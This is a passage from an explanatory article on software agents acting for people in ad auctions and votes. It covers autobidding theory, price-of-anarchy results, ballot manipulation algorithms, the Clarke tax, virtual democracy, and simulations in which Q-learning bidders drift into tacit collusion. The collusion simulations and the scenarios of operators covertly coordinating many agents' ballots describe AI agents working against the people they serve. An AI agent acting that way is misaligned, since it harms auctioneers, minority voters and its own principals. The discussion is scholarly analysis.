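| "Desk lamp" | 10 | 120 | 12 |
| "Home office" | 10 | 200 | 20 |

The agent buys the first two groups, which bring 20 sales at an average of 8.50 euros. Adding the third would raise the average to 12.33, above the target. The agent can pay 12 euros a sale in the second group, which is also more than the target, because the cheap sales in the first group keep the average down. If a sale earned Ruth exactly 10 euros before advertising costs, she would make 50 euros from the first group alone but only 30 from both.

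### One factor for every bid

Rivals' bids set the prices in a second-price auction, so the agent's own bid doesn't change them. Its best strategy is to buy the cheapest sales first and stop when a constraint binds. It can do this without knowing the prices in advance by bidding μ × v_j for each search, where v_j is the search's value and the factor μ is the same for every search. Economists call this uniform bidding. The agent then wins exactly those searches whose price per sale is below μ. In Ruth's case, any μ between 12 and 20 euros produces the best result.

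The best factor is μ = (1 + α_T × T) / (α_T + α_B). α_B is the number of extra sales the agent could win if the budget were one euro larger, and α_T is the same for one euro of extra room under the target T. A constraint that doesn't bind has an α of zero. Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta proved that this formula comes within a few searches of the optimum, but only if the auction is strategy-proof for ordinary bidders. In a first-price auction, the agent can do better by bidding low where it has little competition and spending the savings elsewhere.

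The agent has to find the factor by trial. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising*, a survey by Google researchers Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues (2024), describes a simple rule for an agent that maximizes value minus price within a budget B over m auctions. The agent bids v / (1 + α), where v is its value for the item and α starts at 0. After each auction it adds η × (p − B/m) to α, where p is what it just paid and η is a small step size, keeping α at or above zero. With 100 euros for 1,000 auctions, the agent aims to spend 0.10 per auction. If η is 0.03, paying 0.50 raises α by 0.012 and lowers later bids, while losing an auction reduces α by 0.003. Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta instead used multiplicative weights on the constraints rather than on the bids. A constraint gains weight when the agent violates it, which lowers the factor.

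When several agents adjust their factors at once, the factors may never settle. The survey describes work by Paes Leme and colleagues in which two agents can end up in either of two stable outcomes, depending on where they start, and three agents can cycle forever. Most theorists therefore study equilibria directly, meaning sets of bids at which no agent can win more value without breaking its constraint. The single-factor model is still standard. *Complexity of Autobidding Equilibria in GSP Sponsored Shopping* (2026), for example, uses it.

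### Why the second-price auction loses its usual virtue

With ordinary bidders, a second-price auction gives each item to the person who values it most. With autobidders it may not, and *Towards Efficient Auctions in an Auto-bidding World* (Deng, Mao and colleagues, 2021) gives an example. Two agents bid on two items, and each must keep its total spending at or below the total value of the items it wins. The number e is small, say 0.01.

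| | Item A | Item B |
|---|---|---|
| Value to agent 1 | 1 | e |
| Value to agent 2 | 0 | 1 |

No other agent bids for A, so agent 1 gets it free and has 1 euro of slack. Agent 2 bids 1 for B. Agent 1 uses a factor of 150, bids 1.50 for B, wins it and pays 1. It has now spent 1 and received a total value of 1.01, so it meets its constraint. Agent 2 could take B back only by paying 1.50 for something worth 1 to it. The outcome is therefore stable, but its total value is 1 + e when 2 was possible.

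The argument for honest bidding in Ruth's lamp auction applied to each item separately, and a bid above the item's value could only lead to a loss. Here the constraint applies to both items together, so the agent can use its gain on A to cover a loss on B. If agent 1's advertiser cared about profit, it would have been better off with A alone, because also winning B reduces its value minus price from 1 to 0.01. The operator collects 1 euro instead of about 0.01.

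The efficient outcome is also stable in this example. If agent 2 bids 2 for B, agent 1 can't afford to outbid it, and agent 2 pays only agent 1's small bid. The values alone don't determine which of the two outcomes occurs.

### The price of anarchy

The price of anarchy measures how bad such outcomes can get. It is the total value of the best possible allocation divided by the total value at equilibrium, in the worst case over all sets of values and all equilibria. A price of anarchy of 2 means that up to half the value may be lost. Total value here usually means "liquid welfare", which counts each advertiser's sales at its target cost, up to its budget. Liquid welfare is also the most that an operator could collect from the advertisers, so a low price of anarchy doesn't mean that advertisers keep much of the value.

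Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta proved that the price of anarchy of a second-price auction is at most 2, and the example above shows that it can't be lower. For agents with only return targets, and with values scaled so that each may spend up to its total value, the proof is short:

1. If an item goes to the agent that should have it, nothing is lost.
2. If it goes to another agent, the winner pays at least the rightful agent's bid. That bid is at least the rightful agent's value, since an agent without a budget gains nothing from a factor below 1.
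3. The value lost on misplaced items is therefore no more than total spending, which the constraints keep at or below the total value obtained.

So the best allocation is worth at most twice what the agents get.

Liaw, Mehta and Perlroth (2022), in *Efficiency of non-truthful auctions under auto-bidding*, found that a first-price auction also has a price of anarchy of exactly 2 when agents have return targets and can choose each bid freely. *Efficiency of the First-Price Auction in the Autobidding World* (2022) extends this result to agents that randomize their bids. If each agent has to use a single factor for all its bids, however, a first-price auction loses no efficiency. More freedom lets each agent do better for its own advertiser, but it can reduce the total value across advertisers.

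Budgets reverse that comparison. *Efficiency of Non-Truthful Auctions in Auto-bidding with Budget Constraints* (2023) proves that the loss can grow with the number of advertisers when each agent uses a single factor for all its bids, because raising every bid in proportion may take an agent straight from winning nothing to exceeding its budget. When agents can set each bid freely, the price of anarchy stays at 2, provided no single search is worth more to an advertiser than its whole budget.

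| Auction | Price of anarchy | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Second-price | 2 | One factor per agent; targets and budgets |
| First-price | 2 | Free choice of bids; targets only |
| First-price | 1 | One factor per agent; targets only |
| First-price | Up to the number of advertisers | One factor per agent; targets and budgets |
| Any auction without chance | At least 2 | Highest bid wins; prices have no upper limit |
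| Best known auctions with chance | About 1.9 if strategy-proof, 1.8 if not | Two bidders; targets only |

*Autobidding Equilibria in Sponsored Shopping* (2026) extends the theory to a more realistic setting, auctions that place several products in shopping results. An equilibrium always exists, and the price of anarchy is again exactly 2. This holds under the generalized second-price rule, in which each winner pays according to the next-highest bid, and under the VCG rule, a version of the second-price auction that stays strategy-proof with several slots. *Tight Inapproximability for Welfare-Maximizing Autobidding Equilibria* (2026) shows that finding even an approximately best equilibrium is computationally hard in general, including when no advertiser has a budget, so an operator can't simply compute a good equilibrium and steer the agents to it.

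According to the survey by Aggarwal and colleagues, the guarantee of half the best value also holds on average over time when all the agents adjust their factors by rules like the one above, even if the bids never settle into an equilibrium. The guarantee is a worst-case bound, not an estimate of how much value advertisers lose in a typical market.

### Auctions adapted to autobidders

An operator that knows the advertisers' values can use them to correct the auction. Deng and colleagues proposed adding a boost of c times the bidder's value to each bid. The highest total wins, and the winner pays the second-highest total minus its own boost. With c = 1 in the example above, agent 2's total for B is 1 + 1 = 2. Agent 1's boost is 0.01, so it would have to pay 1.99 to win B, which it can't do because its total value is 1.01.

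Boosts guarantee at least (c + 1)/(c + 2) of the best total value, which is two thirds for c = 1. That guarantee is tight. If item A were worth 2 to agent 1, the agent could afford the 1.99 and would again take B, for a total of 2.01 out of a possible 3. A larger c brings the guarantee closer to 100%, but the boost is also subtracted from the winner's payment, so revenue approaches zero as c grows. Deng and colleagues found in empirical tests that a moderate boost could raise both welfare and revenue. Their guarantee assumes only that agents respect their constraints and avoid plainly inferior factors.

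Reserve prices, which are minimum prices for a slot, remove slack that agents would otherwise spend badly. Suppose the operator charges each bidder at least 80% of its value. Agent 1 then pays 0.80 for A and has too little slack left to buy B for 1. Agent 2 gets B, and the operator collects at least 1.60 instead of 1. The survey attributes the general result to Balseiro and colleagues. If the operator's estimate of each value is between γ times the true value and the true value itself, reserves lower the price of anarchy to 2 − γ, or 1.2 for γ = 0.8. Adding boosts lowers it to 2/(1 + γ), or about 1.11. An estimate that is too high can prevent a sale. *Revenue Guarantees in Autobidding Platforms* (2026) cites the finding that reserves can improve both revenue and welfare at once.

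Advertisers may like reserves less than operators do. A minimum price of 80% of a bidder's value takes most of the bidder's gain. The invented bid of 9.90 in Ruth's lamp auction had much the same effect, but the reserve is part of the stated rules. Theorists often assume that the operator knows bidders' values because its own software predicts clicks and sales. That assumption fails if an advertiser uses another company's agent, which sends the auction only bids.

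Randomized auctions need no information except the bids. In *Auction Design in an Auto-bidding Setting* (Mehta, 2022), the higher of two bidders wins outright if its bid is at least 1.7 times the other. Otherwise, the higher bidder wins 60% of the time and the lower bidder wins 40% of the time. Keeping this auction strategy-proof makes an outright win cost about 12% more than in a second-price auction. Agent 1 could therefore no longer afford to win B outright, but it could still win B some of the time. Mehta proved a price of anarchy of about 1.896. Liaw, Mehta and Perlroth reduced it to 1.8 by letting the odds shift gradually with the ratio of the two bids and charging winners their own bids.

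The drawback is that the auction sometimes gives a slot to the wrong bidder by design. The benefit also shrinks as more bidders compete. Liaw and colleagues proved that with 18 bidders, no auction that uses only bids and treats all bidders alike can guarantee much more than 55% of the best total value, and the limit falls towards 50% as the number of bidders grows. The benefit with a few bidders, such as three or four, is less clear. Mehta wrote that the method extends to any fixed number of bidders but did not include a proof, and the survey still listed this as an open problem two years later.

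### Misstating a budget or target

All these guarantees take the advertisers' reports as given. *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* (Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth, 2023) examines whether an advertiser could win more by misstating its budget or target to its own agent. In the paper's example, two advertisers compete for four searches in second-price auctions. Advertiser 1 has a budget of 20 euros and advertiser 2 has a budget of 49 euros.

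| | Search 1 | Search 2 | Search 3 | Search 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to advertiser 1 | 2.1 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Value to advertiser 2 | 1 | 20 | 25 | 100 |

If both advertisers report honestly, their agents can settle on factors of 0.70 and 0.91. Advertiser 1 then wins searches 1 and 2, worth 42.1 to it, for 19.11 euros. Winning search 3 as well would raise its total cost to 41.86. If advertiser 1 instead reports a budget of only 10 euros, the agents can settle on factors of 1 and 0.217. Advertiser 1 then wins the first three searches, worth 72.1 to it, for 10 euros, about half what it paid before. Its agent's higher bids make search 3 too expensive for advertiser 2, which pays 20 for search 4 and would have to pay 50 to win both.

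The gain depends on which equilibrium the agents reach. An honest report of 20 also allows advertiser 1 to win the first three searches, with factors of 1 and 0.43. If agents may bid above value, this is not the only possible allocation after the misreport, contrary to what Alimohammadi and colleagues state. At factors of 0.54 and 1.1, advertiser 1 wins only search 1, worth 2.1, and neither agent can afford to win more. So the example shows that a false report can lead to a better result than an honest one, but not that advertiser 1 could count on it.

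First-price auctions have the same problem. An agent that can choose every bid freely wins a search by bidding just above its rival, so it pays about what it would have paid in a second-price auction. In a model where each search is a negligible part of the market, Alimohammadi and colleagues proved that the two formats give the same outcomes and that an advertiser can gain by lying to its agent in both. The same is true of every strategy-proof auction that always sells, treats bidders alike and depends only on the ratios between bids. Dube counts these cases as positive within-range regret.

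A first-price auction rewards honest reports if every agent must use a single factor. When one advertiser raises its reported budget, all factors rise or stay the same, so prices do too, and only that advertiser can win more searches. But a single factor is not the best way to bid in a first-price auction, and advertisers could try to get around it by splitting one campaign into several with different targets. Alimohammadi and colleagues also found that two advertisers have less reason to misreport when their values rise and fall together across searches, so that they compete hard for every search.

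Their test of honesty is very demanding, because the worst equilibrium after an honest report has to be at least as good as the best one after any false report. In *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, Liaw and Zhu (2025) instead assumed that a cautious advertiser compares the worst outcome of each report, and an optimistic one compares the best. In a second-price auction, neither type of advertiser gains by reporting a target cost per sale lower than the true one. Liaw and Zhu did not consider higher reports, since these could make the agent exceed the advertiser's true target.

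To prove the cautious case, Liaw and Zhu start from the worst outcome when the advertiser is honest, then construct an equilibrium under the lower target in which the advertiser wins only some of the same searches. In this construction, winners can bid without limit so that nobody can take a search from them, which real autobidders are unlikely to do. The result for agents restricted to a single factor is more realistic, but they proved it only for two advertisers. Neither result covers budgets, the constraint that advertiser 1 misstated above. Liaw and Zhu also cite a design by Wang and colleagues, the Coupled First-Price Auction, that meets the stricter test over repeated auctions.

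## Theory: voting rules when software casts the ballots

Most votes involve no payments, so honest voters lack the protection that a second-price auction gives honest bidders. Under nearly every rule for choosing among three or more options, a voter can sometimes get a better result by casting a false ballot, and software can look for such ballots with little computation. Computer scientists have tried making the search too hard and charging voters for their influence. A newer approach is virtual democracy, in which people describe their preferences in advance and software models of those people vote.

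### How an agent finds a false ballot

Suppose Ruth, Tom and Ines add the zoo to the options for their day out. The Borda count now gives 3, 2, 1 and 0 points for the four places on a ballot, and ties still go to the option that comes first in the alphabet. Their honest ballots are:

| Voter | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Picnic | Museum | Boat trip | Zoo |
| Tom | Picnic | Museum | Zoo | Boat trip |
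| Ines | Museum | Boat trip | Zoo | Picnic |

The museum beats the picnic by 7 points to 6. If Ruth's agent knows the other two ballots, it can get her the picnic with a procedure from Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick's *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election* (1989):

1. Put the picnic first. With Tom's 3 points, it has 6.
2. For second place, find an option that would stay behind the picnic. The museum would reach 7, so the agent picks the boat trip, which reaches 4.
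3. Do the same for third place. The museum would reach 6 and win the tie-break, so the agent picks the zoo, which reaches 3.
4. Put the museum last. It stays at 5, and the picnic wins.

If the agent gets stuck because every remaining option would beat the picnic, no ballot can make the picnic win, and the agent can try Ruth's next choice. Bartholdi and colleagues proved that the procedure always finds a winning ballot if one exists under the Borda count, plurality voting (most first places wins) or Copeland's rule, which scores each option by its head-to-head wins minus its losses. With twenty options, there are 2.4 quintillion possible ballots, but the procedure needs at most 190 checks.

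Ruth told her agent the truth and the agent served her well, so none of the three links failed. Problems start when other voters and their agents do the same. *AI's War on Manipulation* (Faliszewski and Procaccia, 2010) gives the example of an imaginary country that votes by Borda count on three options, L, B and U. Of its 209 voters, 104 rank them L, B, U; 98 rank them B, L, U; and 7 rank them U, B, L.

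| Ballots | L | B | U | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 306 | 307 | 14 | B |
| Two supporters of L put B last | 306 | 305 | 16 | L |
| All supporters of L and B put the rival last | 208 | 203 | 216 | U |

In the last row, the option that 202 of the 209 voters like least wins. Faliszewski and Procaccia expect more manipulation from software agents than from people, because agents have the patience and computing power to manipulate and no moral obligation to be honest. Copying adds to the risk, since an expert needs to write the voting program only once. If thousands of people run it, thousands of agents will try the same manipulation, each acting as if everyone else were voting honestly. An operator that cast the ballots of all of L's supporters could avoid the result in the last row by changing only two of them.

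### Making the search too hard

Bartholdi and colleagues hoped that a voting rule could resist manipulation if finding a useful false ballot took too much computation. Their example is second-order Copeland, which some chess federations use in tournaments. It breaks ties under Copeland's rule by adding up the scores of the opponents that each tied option defeated. Moving an option up the ballot can therefore help a rival that has beaten it, so an agent can't judge each place on the ballot separately. Counting the votes is still quick, but deciding whether a useful false ballot exists is NP-complete, which means it belongs to a large family of problems that no known method solves in reasonable time in every case. By 2010, Faliszewski and Procaccia knew of only two other natural rules with this kind of resistance to a single manipulator. One was the single transferable vote, which repeatedly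 eliminates the option with the fewest first places.

NP-completeness gives little protection in a typical vote among a few options. With five options, an agent can try all 120 possible ballots. Even with many options, NP-completeness concerns only the hardest cases, and most cases may be easy. Faliszewski and Procaccia give the example of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums, which is also NP-complete but which computers solve quickly when the numbers are small.

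Later work studied how often a voter can gain from a false ballot in a randomly chosen election. Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, considered rules that treat all options alike, with n voters, q ≥ 4 options and every ballot equally likely. They proved that some voter can gain from a false ballot with probability at least ε² / (10⁴ n³ q³⁰), where ε measures how far the rule is from a dictatorship. For ten voters, four options and ε = 0.5, this bound is about 2 in 10²⁶, which is too low to be of much use for a particular small election. But the bound shrinks only as a power of n and q, so a designer can't make manipulable elections exponentially rare as elections grow, except by moving close to dictatorship. *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011) shows that with three options, even a random false ballot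 from a random voter helps that voter with non-negligible probability. It also cites several studies that found typical elections fairly easy to manipulate.

All these results are about random ballots, and real ones have more structure. The hardness results assume that the manipulator can see everyone else's ballot. This makes sense for proving that a rule is safe, since a problem that is hard with full information is no easier with less. But a manipulation that is easy with full information may be difficult for an agent that has to guess how others will vote. Secret ballots probably protect a vote better than complicated rules do, but they don't protect it from an operator that runs many of the agents and sees their ballots before anyone else.

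### The Clarke tax

Adding payments can make a vote strategy-proof. The economist E. H. Clarke described such a scheme in 1971, and Ephrati and Rosenschein (1991) proposed it for software agents in *The Clarke Tax as a Consensus Mechanism Among Automated Agents*. They saw negotiation mainly as a way to find out what each agent wants, so a vote that revealed preferences directly would reduce the need for it.

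Suppose Ruth, Tom and Ines are deciding whether to rent a boat together for the summer. Each states how much renting it would be worth to them after paying a fixed share of the rent. Ines gets seasick, so her value is negative. They rent the boat if the sum of the three values is positive. Any voter whose ballot changes the result pays the margin by which the other two voters' values favored the opposite decision.

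| Voter | Net value of A | Sum of the other two | Tax | Result after tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 30 | −20 | 20 | 10 |
| Tom | 20 | −10 | 10 | 10 |
| Ines | −40 | 50 | 0 | −40 |

The sum is 10, so the boat wins. Without Ruth, the others would have rejected it by 20 euros, so she pays 20. Tom pays 10 for the same reason. Ines pays nothing because the boat would have won without her too.

As in a second-price auction, a voter's own statement affects the result but not the price. Tom still pays 10 if he states a value of 11. If he states 5, the sum falls to −5 and he loses a boat worth 10 euros more to him than the tax. Ines could block the boat by stating −60, but she would pay a tax of 50 to avoid a loss of 40.

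The scheme adds up people's euros as if a euro mattered equally to everyone. If Ruth is rich, 30 euros may mean less to her than 10 euros mean to Ines, and the vote then favours the person with more money. Software agents may have no common currency. Ephrati and Rosenschein suggested that agents could record debts and pay them off by working towards one another's goals, but noted that an agent might keep joining new groups to escape its debts.

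The group can't share out the revenue either. Suppose each voter gets back a third of the 30 euros. If Ines states −49 instead of −40, the boat still wins, but Ruth's tax rises to 29 and Tom's to 19, so Ines receives 16 euros instead of 10. To remove this incentive to lie, the money has to leave the group. In this example, renting the boat creates 10 euros of value and costs 30 in tax, so the three would have been better off in total if they had never considered it. Ephrati and Rosenschein proposed paying the tax to agents outside the voting group. They also expected the total tax to fall in larger groups, where a single ballot rarely changes the result.

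Coalitions can defeat the scheme. If Ruth and Tom both state 100, removing either ballot alone would not change the boat's win, so neither pays anything. This would be true even if Ines stood to lose 70, more than Ruth and Tom gain together. Ephrati and Rosenschein left this problem open. Delegation makes it especially worrying, because an operator that runs both agents could coordinate their ballots without telling Ruth or Tom.

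Somebody also has to draw up the options and assign values to them. In one of Ephrati and Rosenschein's examples, three agents want different arrangements of coloured blocks. If each agent values an arrangement by how much of its goal is already met, the winning arrangement suits one agent perfectly, and that agent pays a tax. If each instead counts the moves it would still need to reach its goal, the winner is a compromise one move away from everybody's goal, and nobody pays. The Clarke tax rewards an agent for submitting its true values, but the agent still has to work them out from what its principal wants. Agents can also gain by declaring false goals beforehand if a program uses those goals to compute the best compromise directly or to share out the work.

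*Distributed consensus mechanisms for self-interested heterogeneous agents* adds that agents have to give up all privacy about their preferences and need a central agent to count the votes, which Ruth would have to trust. Ephrati and Rosenschein (1996) point out in *Deriving consensus in multiagent systems* that the designer sets only the rules, while each builder can design an agent in any way. The tax gives a builder a reason to make its agent honest if the builder cares about the interests of the agent's principal.

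### Letting models of people vote

Virtual democracy saves people from voting on every decision. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, applied it to an extreme case, a self-driving car with failed brakes that can only choose whom to hit. The method has four steps:

1. **Collect.** Visitors to the Moral Machine website compared pairs of accidents and chose the less bad one. About 1.3 million people made 18 million comparisons, or 14 each on average.
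2. **Learn.** From these comparisons, an algorithm estimates how much weight each person gives to features such as the victims' number and age. The weighted sum of an outcome's features is its score for that person.
3. **Summarise.** The algorithm averages everyone's weights into a single model of society.
4. **Aggregate.** When a decision comes up, the system uses this model to predict how people would rank the options, and applies a voting rule.

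Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the choice of voting rule hardly matters in the last step. Their summary model gives each option an average score plus random variation of the same size for all options. For any two options, a ranking that puts the one with the higher average score ahead is therefore at least as common as the same ranking with the two swapped. As a result, the option with the highest average score is a winner under plurality, the Borda count, Copeland's rule and many others. But the rules agree largely because the averaging has already removed the disagreements that would lead them to different results.

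Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined how the averaging affects minorities. They assumed two groups, each with uniform preferences, and treated each group's weights as an arrow. The average of the arrows settles every dispute. If the two arrows are at right angles, their formula shows that a minority of 30% gets its way in 26% of disputes. If the arrows are 150 degrees apart, its share drops to 13%. So even when everybody is honest, a minority wins less than its proportionate share of disputes, and the shortfall grows with the disagreement.

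The minority does even worse when people misreport. If the minority's arrow points 90 degrees to the left, the majority can point its own about 25 degrees to the right, and the average is then exactly what the majority actually wants. The minority has too little weight to do the same. Feffer and colleagues proved that the majority wins every dispute whenever there is a stable pair of reports, meaning that neither group could gain by changing its report. Sometimes no stable pair exists.

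A better learning algorithm would not solve this problem, because the problem lies in what people tell their agents. It arises only when a group acts together, since one person among 1.3 million can barely move an average. The system could instead draw one person at random for each decision and follow that person's model. People would then do best by reporting honestly, and a 30% minority would win 30% of disputes on average. However, someone with very unusual views would occasionally decide alone, and Feffer and colleagues say this method also has fundamental shortcomings.

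### Which rules withstand prediction errors

If the group is small and has time, the system can skip the summary and let each person's model vote separately. Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, did this for a non-profit that decides which charity receives each food donation. Donors, recipients, volunteers and employees each made about 100 comparisons. The models then predicted each person's ranking of hundreds of possible recipients. Because the predictions contain errors, Kahng and colleagues looked for voting rules that would usually give the same result on the predicted rankings as on people's true rankings.

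The Mallows model describes the errors in the predicted rankings. It starts from a person's true ranking and counts d, the number of pairs of options that a predicted ranking puts in the wrong order. The probability of that prediction is proportional to φ^d, where φ is between 0 and 1 and a higher φ makes errors more likely. With three options and φ = 0.5, the prediction is exactly right 38% of the time and completely reversed 5% of the time. Each person has their own true ranking, and the errors are independent across people.

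Under this model, the Borda count is robust. If one option's average score is far enough ahead of another's, the chance that prediction errors reverse their order shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. Rules that follow pairwise majorities, such as Copeland's, are not robust. They rank options by their head-to-head results whenever those results contain no cycle.

The reason is that prediction errors swap neighbouring options far more often than distant ones. Suppose 60 voters rank five options P, Q, R, S, T, and 40 voters rank them Q, R, S, T, P. With φ = 0.5, a model of someone in the larger group wrongly puts Q ahead of P a third of the time. The smaller group ranks P four places below Q, so models of its members reverse the two only about 11% of the time.

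| | True rankings | Predicted rankings (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Voters who put P ahead of Q | 60 | 44 |
| Voters who put Q ahead of P | 40 | 56 |
| Borda points per voter for P | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Borda points per voter for Q | 3.4 | 2.8 |

The errors turn a clear majority for P into a clear majority for Q, and adding voters in the same proportions makes the wrong result more certain. The Borda count is robust in the sense that it puts Q first in both columns, but 60 of the 100 voters prefer P, so this robustness doesn't help anyone who thinks P should win.

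Kahng and colleagues also ran simulations with 100 voters and 40 options. For φ up to 0.3, they saw no reversals when the voters' true rankings were broadly similar. At higher error rates, reversals quickly became rarer as the gap in Borda scores grew, including when the voters fell into two groups with opposite tastes. The real system's φ is less clear. Its models predicted about 90% of comparisons correctly, which gives φ = 0.11 if the compared options were always neighbours in the person's ranking. Kahng and colleagues considered that too optimistic, because options far apart in the ranking are easier to order. If the options were typically ten places apart, φ could be as high as 0.89 by their formula.

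They chose the Borda count for the food charity, although it is easy to manipulate with ordinary ballots. Virtual democracy makes that weakness less serious. A person who makes 100 comparisons in advance doesn't know which decisions will come up, so they can't easily tailor a lie to any of them. Feffer and colleagues nevertheless warn that replacing averaging with the Borda count does not necessarily prevent strategic reports.

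### How much to tell an agent that votes

People may decide that describing their preferences isn't worth the effort. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Chen, Huang and Luo, 2025) models this as a game between two people who each want a certain value on a scale, such as the length of a day out. Their AI agents start from the same default guess about what people want, and each person chooses only how much to reveal to their agent. The agent then states a value between the default and the person's wish, and the more the person reveals, the closer that value is to the wish. The group adopts the average of the two stated values. Each person's loss is the squared distance between this average and their wish, plus the effort of revealing, which grows without limit as revelation approaches 100%.

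In equilibrium, neither person, one person or both reveal some information, but nobody reveals everything. A person whose wish is close enough to the default may reveal nothing. The table applies the simple formulas from Chen and colleagues' simulations to a day out, with a default of 5 hours. If taking part directly adds more to each person's loss than the amount in the last column, the pair's total loss is lower with agents.

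| Wishes | Revealed to the agents | Agents' decision | Decision in person | Break-even cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth 5.5, Tom 5.5 | Nothing | 5 hours | 5.5 hours | 0.25 |
| Ruth 8, Tom 8 | 67% each | 7 hours | 8 hours | 2.1 |
| Ruth 8, Tom 6 | Ruth 81%, Tom nothing | 6.2 hours | 7 hours | 1.4 |
| Ruth 8, Ines 2 | 89% each | 5 hours | 5 hours | 2.2 |

Ruth and Tom both want 8 hours and get 7, because each relies partly on the other to correct the agents' default. Ruth and Ines reveal more, since each has to offset the other's influence. Their agents reach the same decision as the two would in person, but agents that had been told nothing would also reach it, because Ruth's and Ines's efforts cancel out. In the third row, Tom tells his agent nothing but does better than he would in person, because Ruth's agent understates her wish, which moves the decision closer to his.

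According to the model, agents suit a group when meeting in person is burdensome, when people's wishes are close to the default, or when capable software makes preferences easy to convey. Chen and colleagues compare a group in which everybody uses an agent with one in which everybody attends. Nobody in the game chooses between the two, so the model doesn't establish when an individual would send an agent. The model also rules out lying, although Ruth would have an obvious reason to tell her agent, falsely, that she wants 11 hours, since the group averages the statements. Its results therefore concern honest but incomplete reports to an agent that is otherwise accurate and loyal.

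### When many agents share one model

Noothigattu and colleagues quote an argument by Conitzer and co-authors that combining many people's moral views can cancel out individual mistakes. Kahng and colleagues' proof that the Borda count is robust relies on the same idea, because it multiplies the error probabilities of different voters. That step is valid only if the errors are independent, which they are not if everybody's agent runs on the same language model and makes the same mistakes.

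Suppose 60 of 100 voters prefer the museum to the picnic, and each voter's agent has a 10% chance of getting that preference backwards. If the errors are independent, the agents cast 58 votes for the museum on average, and the chance of a majority for the picnic is well below 1%. But if all the agents share one model that misreads every voter 10% of the time, the picnic wins 10% of the time, and adding more voters would not lower that chance. Testing agents one at a time would not reveal the difference, because each agent is 90% accurate in both cases. Testers would have to check whether the agents make errors on the same decisions.

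In Chen and colleagues' game, the shared error is the default. The error cancels out between Ruth and Ines, who want to move the default in opposite directions, but not between Ruth and Tom. Chen and colleagues analysed only two people, but the same equations extend to larger groups, where each person has less influence and so less reason to make an effort. Eight people who all want 8 hours would get 6 hours. With 18 or more, nobody would tell an agent anything, and the group would get the default of 5 hours. An operator that preferred shorter outings could then set the result by changing the default, without altering any ballots.

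Using several different models helps only to the extent that their errors differ. An advantage of a shared model is that one correction fixes every agent, provided somebody notices the error. The error may not be apparent from the vote, since agents that are all wrong in the same way can produce a large and convincing majority.

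## Simulation: do learning agents stop competing?

Suppose one lamp is auctioned every day, and Ruth and Tom each value it at 10 euros. In a first-price auction, each can win by bidding slightly more than the other, so rivalry should push both bids to nearly 10. If both bid 2 instead and a coin toss settles the tie, each gets a lamp about every other day at a profit of 8 euros. If they had agreed to do this, they would be running a cartel. In tacit collusion, bids or prices are less competitive than rivalry would make them, without any agreement.

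The auctioneer loses most of its revenue either way. Rawat notes in *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) that competition law requires evidence of an agreement or concerted practice, which regulators may not find when software learns to bid low by itself.

In theory, two bidders can keep bids low if both bid the minimum and any higher bid would make both bid competitively from then on. Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, calculated how patient bidders must be for this to work. With the 19 possible bids in their model, bidders must value a gain in the next auction at least 49% as much as the same gain today if the auctions are first-price, and at least 51% as much if they are second-price. The auction format should therefore make almost no difference, but it made a very large difference in their simulations.

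### How a Q-learning bidder works

Two agents bid against each other in a long series of auctions. The item is always worth 1 to both, and they may bid 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 0.95. Each agent uses Q-learning, a standard method of learning by trial and error. It keeps a score for every permitted bid, which estimates what that bid will earn now and in later auctions:

1. Set all 19 scores to 100, which is more than any bid could really earn.
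2. Make the bid with the highest score. Occasionally pick a bid at random instead, 2.5% of the time at first and only 0.3% after 10,000 auctions.
3. Note the payoff, which is 1 minus the price after a win and 0 after a loss.
4. Update the score of the bid just made. The new score is 0.95 × the old score + 0.05 × (the payoff + 0.99 × the highest score on the list).
5. Return to step 2 for the next auction.

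If an agent starts with a bid of 0.30 in a first-price auction and wins, the score for 0.30 falls from 100 to 99.985. If it loses, the score falls to 99.95. Either way, the other bids now have higher scores, so the agent tries them next. The high starting scores therefore make it experiment early. The factor 0.99 in step 4 is the discount factor, which sets how much weight the agent gives to later auctions.

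Unlike the multiplicative-weights agents described earlier, this agent learns only about the bid it made. It also keeps no record of its rival's bids, so it can't carry out a threat.

### Why bids fall in first-price auctions

Banchio and Skrzypacz ran 1,000 simulations of each format, with a million auctions per simulation. They counted a simulation as settled when neither agent's favourite bid had changed for 1,000 auctions, and discarded the few that didn't settle. In second-price auctions, both agents always ended up bidding 0.95, the highest bid allowed. In first-price auctions, the average revenue was only 0.24, with wide variation between simulations.

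Suppose both agents bid 0.30 in a first-price auction. Each wins half the time and earns 0.35 on average. If one of them tries 0.35, it wins every auction and earns 0.65, so it stays there. The other keeps losing and starts to experiment. Once it also reaches 0.35, each agent earns only 0.325. The first agent hasn't updated its score for 0.30 since it last made that bid, so the score is still good and the agent is likely to go back. If the other agent also tries lower bids around then, both return to 0.30 or less. In a second-price auction, the winner pays its rival's bid, so it has no reason to lower its own.

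Banchio and Skrzypacz also tested other explanations. Agents still bid competitively when the winner paid mostly the second-highest bid plus a small share of its own. No bid is always best under that rule, so this is evidence against the idea that second-price auctions are easier to learn because one bid is best whatever the rival does. The results also changed little when agents could experiment only with the bids just above and below their current one, which made a profitable higher bid equally easy to find in both formats. This suggests that trouble finding such bids in first-price auctions doesn't explain the difference between the formats. When the agents started at 0.40 and experimented more, they returned to competitive bids only in the second-price auction.

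The agents also gradually stop experimenting, which could leave them stuck at a bad bid. Banchio and Skrzypacz therefore ran 100 million auctions in which the agents kept experimenting at a constant rate of 0.1%. Bids in the first-price auction were still low most of the time, but they moved among several levels without settling.

### Telling bidders what would have won

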